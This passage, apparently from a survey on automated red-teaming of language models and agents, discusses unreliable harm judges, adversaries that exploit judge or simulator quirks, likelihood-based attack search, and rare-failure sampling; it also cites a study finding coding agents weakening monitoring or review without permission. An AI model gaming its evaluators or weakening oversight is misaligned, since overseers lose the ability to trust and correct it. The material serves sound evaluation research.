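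*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measures how common such errors are. The researchers ran several attacks on four open models and collected human labels for 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful. (The text swaps the percentages, but its description of the ratings fits the counts.) Other judges did little better than guessing on a balanced subset of these replies. Judges probably do better on ordinary text, since one judge had already flagged every reply in the subset, but flagged replies are what a search reports.

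Heavy searching makes the problem worse. One attack in the study samples up to 10,000 replies per request and keeps the one that a judge rates most likely to be harmful. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged replies that really are harmful.

That correction is one of their remedies. Another is to collect several flagged replies for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first. If precision is $q$ and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ flagged replies is harmful is

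$$1 - (1-q)^k.$$

If 22% of the replies a judge flags are real failures, a tester needs 13 flagged replies for a 95% chance that at least one is real, assuming the judge's errors are independent. But a learner that has found a quirk in the judge will keep exploiting it, so the errors are not independent and the tester needs more replies, or a person to read them. Adding judges is less useful than it seems, because the study found behaviours on which nearly all the judges agreed and were consistently wrong.

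The same concern applies to ASTPrompter, which uses Llama Guard both to train the adversary and to count its successes. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that their findings cover only harm as detected by that classifier. StressSim uses a judge only to assess validity, and two people checked its judgments on 100 conversations. Their agreement with the judge was 0.68 and 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When the judge erred, it mostly rejected conversations that people would have accepted.

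For agents, testers can often avoid judging text by checking what the agent did. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), τ-bench counts a task as successful if the final database exactly matches the one correct outcome and the agent's replies contain the required strings. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls the database check unambiguous, but it can still be wrong. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that later audits found errors in the benchmark's tasks and rewards. An adversary would tend to pick such tasks, because an agent that does the right thing would still be marked as failing. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which collected 1,244 explained failures from 22 agent configurations, therefore validates each test's checker and reference solution before relying on them.

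### The probability of a text is not how often people write it

ASTPrompter's likelihood is the probability that the defender would have written the adversary's message. That is a fair measure when a model continues a Reddit thread, since both parts are the same kind of text. In a customer-service chat, the customer and the model write very differently, so the model can assign a low probability to a message full of typing errors even if customers often send such messages.

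Simulated users have a related tendency to be more cooperative than real people, which *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls "benevolence bias". Researchers have responded by training simulators on real users' messages and by adding difficult customers to the tests.

*Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) found that a likelihood signal could detect failed tool calls but not well-formed results that were wrong. A language model can assign a normal likelihood to a wrong price in the right format, even if the real database rarely returns one. Testers have to use the tool's logs to find out how often such faults occur.

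Some testers deliberately ignore how often a failure would occur. Anthropic says that it tests agents in high-stakes simulated situations to find the most concerning actions a model might attempt, regardless of how likely the opportunity is to arise. Other testers measure how often failures occur in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of 4,990 coding sessions from one collection and 0.0% of 3,671 from another, so a single probability model of users could not have produced both figures.

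A text probability is a true frequency when the text is the tested model's own output. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, study this case. For a fixed prompt, let $p(y)$ be the model's probability of reply $y$ and $S$ the set of replies that show some unwanted behaviour. They want to sample from

$$p(y \mid S) = \frac{p(y)}{p(S)} \quad \text{for } y \in S,$$

which covers the whole range of failures in proportion to how often they happen. AST would look for the single most likely one.

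To get exact answers for comparison, the researchers drew 50 million replies to each of 20 prompts from a small model and detected behaviours, such as profanity, by matching patterns. Across their 21 tasks, the probability of the behaviour ranged from one in ten to one in 100,000. No method they tried was faithful while using few model calls. Writing special prompts took few calls but stopped improving after about 100,000. Collecting failures by plain sampling and fine-tuning on them caught up with prompting after about a million calls, and none of the more elaborate training methods beat it overall. The elaborate methods learn partly from their own samples, which contained too few failures to learn from on the rarest tasks.

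Xun and colleagues allow only a yes-or-no label, so these learners have no miss distance. Transluce, the nonprofit lab behind the benchmark, has also worked on a smoother signal. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a Transluce speaker describes sampling from a separate model to calculate a lower bound on how likely a prompt is to produce a behaviour. With this bound, a learner can earn reward for progress before the behaviour appears. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the lab used the bound to train reinforcement learners that write realistic prompts for open models.

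### Unrepeatable replies and forgetful tools

A language model usually picks each token at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found 515 model-task pairs in which the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others under identical conditions. If the model runs on the tester's own computer, setting a seed can control much of this variation. The provider of a hosted model controls the hardware and software, and the service may not accept a seed, or may give different replies to the same prompt and seed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* avoided hosted models partly because companies change or withdraw them without notice.

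Chakraborty and colleagues handle random replies by storing them. When the search returns to a prompt it has already tried, the wrapper reuses the five saved decisions, so the path replays exactly. This makes the search consistent, but it also preserves any sampling error in those five decisions. If a model makes a dangerous choice 10% of the time, all five samples will miss it in 59% of cases, and no later visit can correct that. A tester should draw new samples before reporting a failure. StressSim measures reliability on five valid runs per task for a similar reason.

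*CM2* (2026) explains that researchers use language models to simulate tools because maintaining real programming interfaces for many tools takes so much engineering. But a simulated booking system may lose track of a sale that a real one would record, and sell the same seat twice. If an agent then double-books, the simulator caused the failure, and an adversary can learn to provoke such failures. Without a database, the wrapper also has no final state to check.

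Developers can add state to a dataset that lacks it. *ARGUS* (2026), for example, turned MultiWOZ, originally a collection of dialogues, into an environment with a database that the agent can change, functions that carry out transactions, and checks on the final state. The wrapper can then copy the database along with the conversation and restore both when the search returns to an earlier turn.
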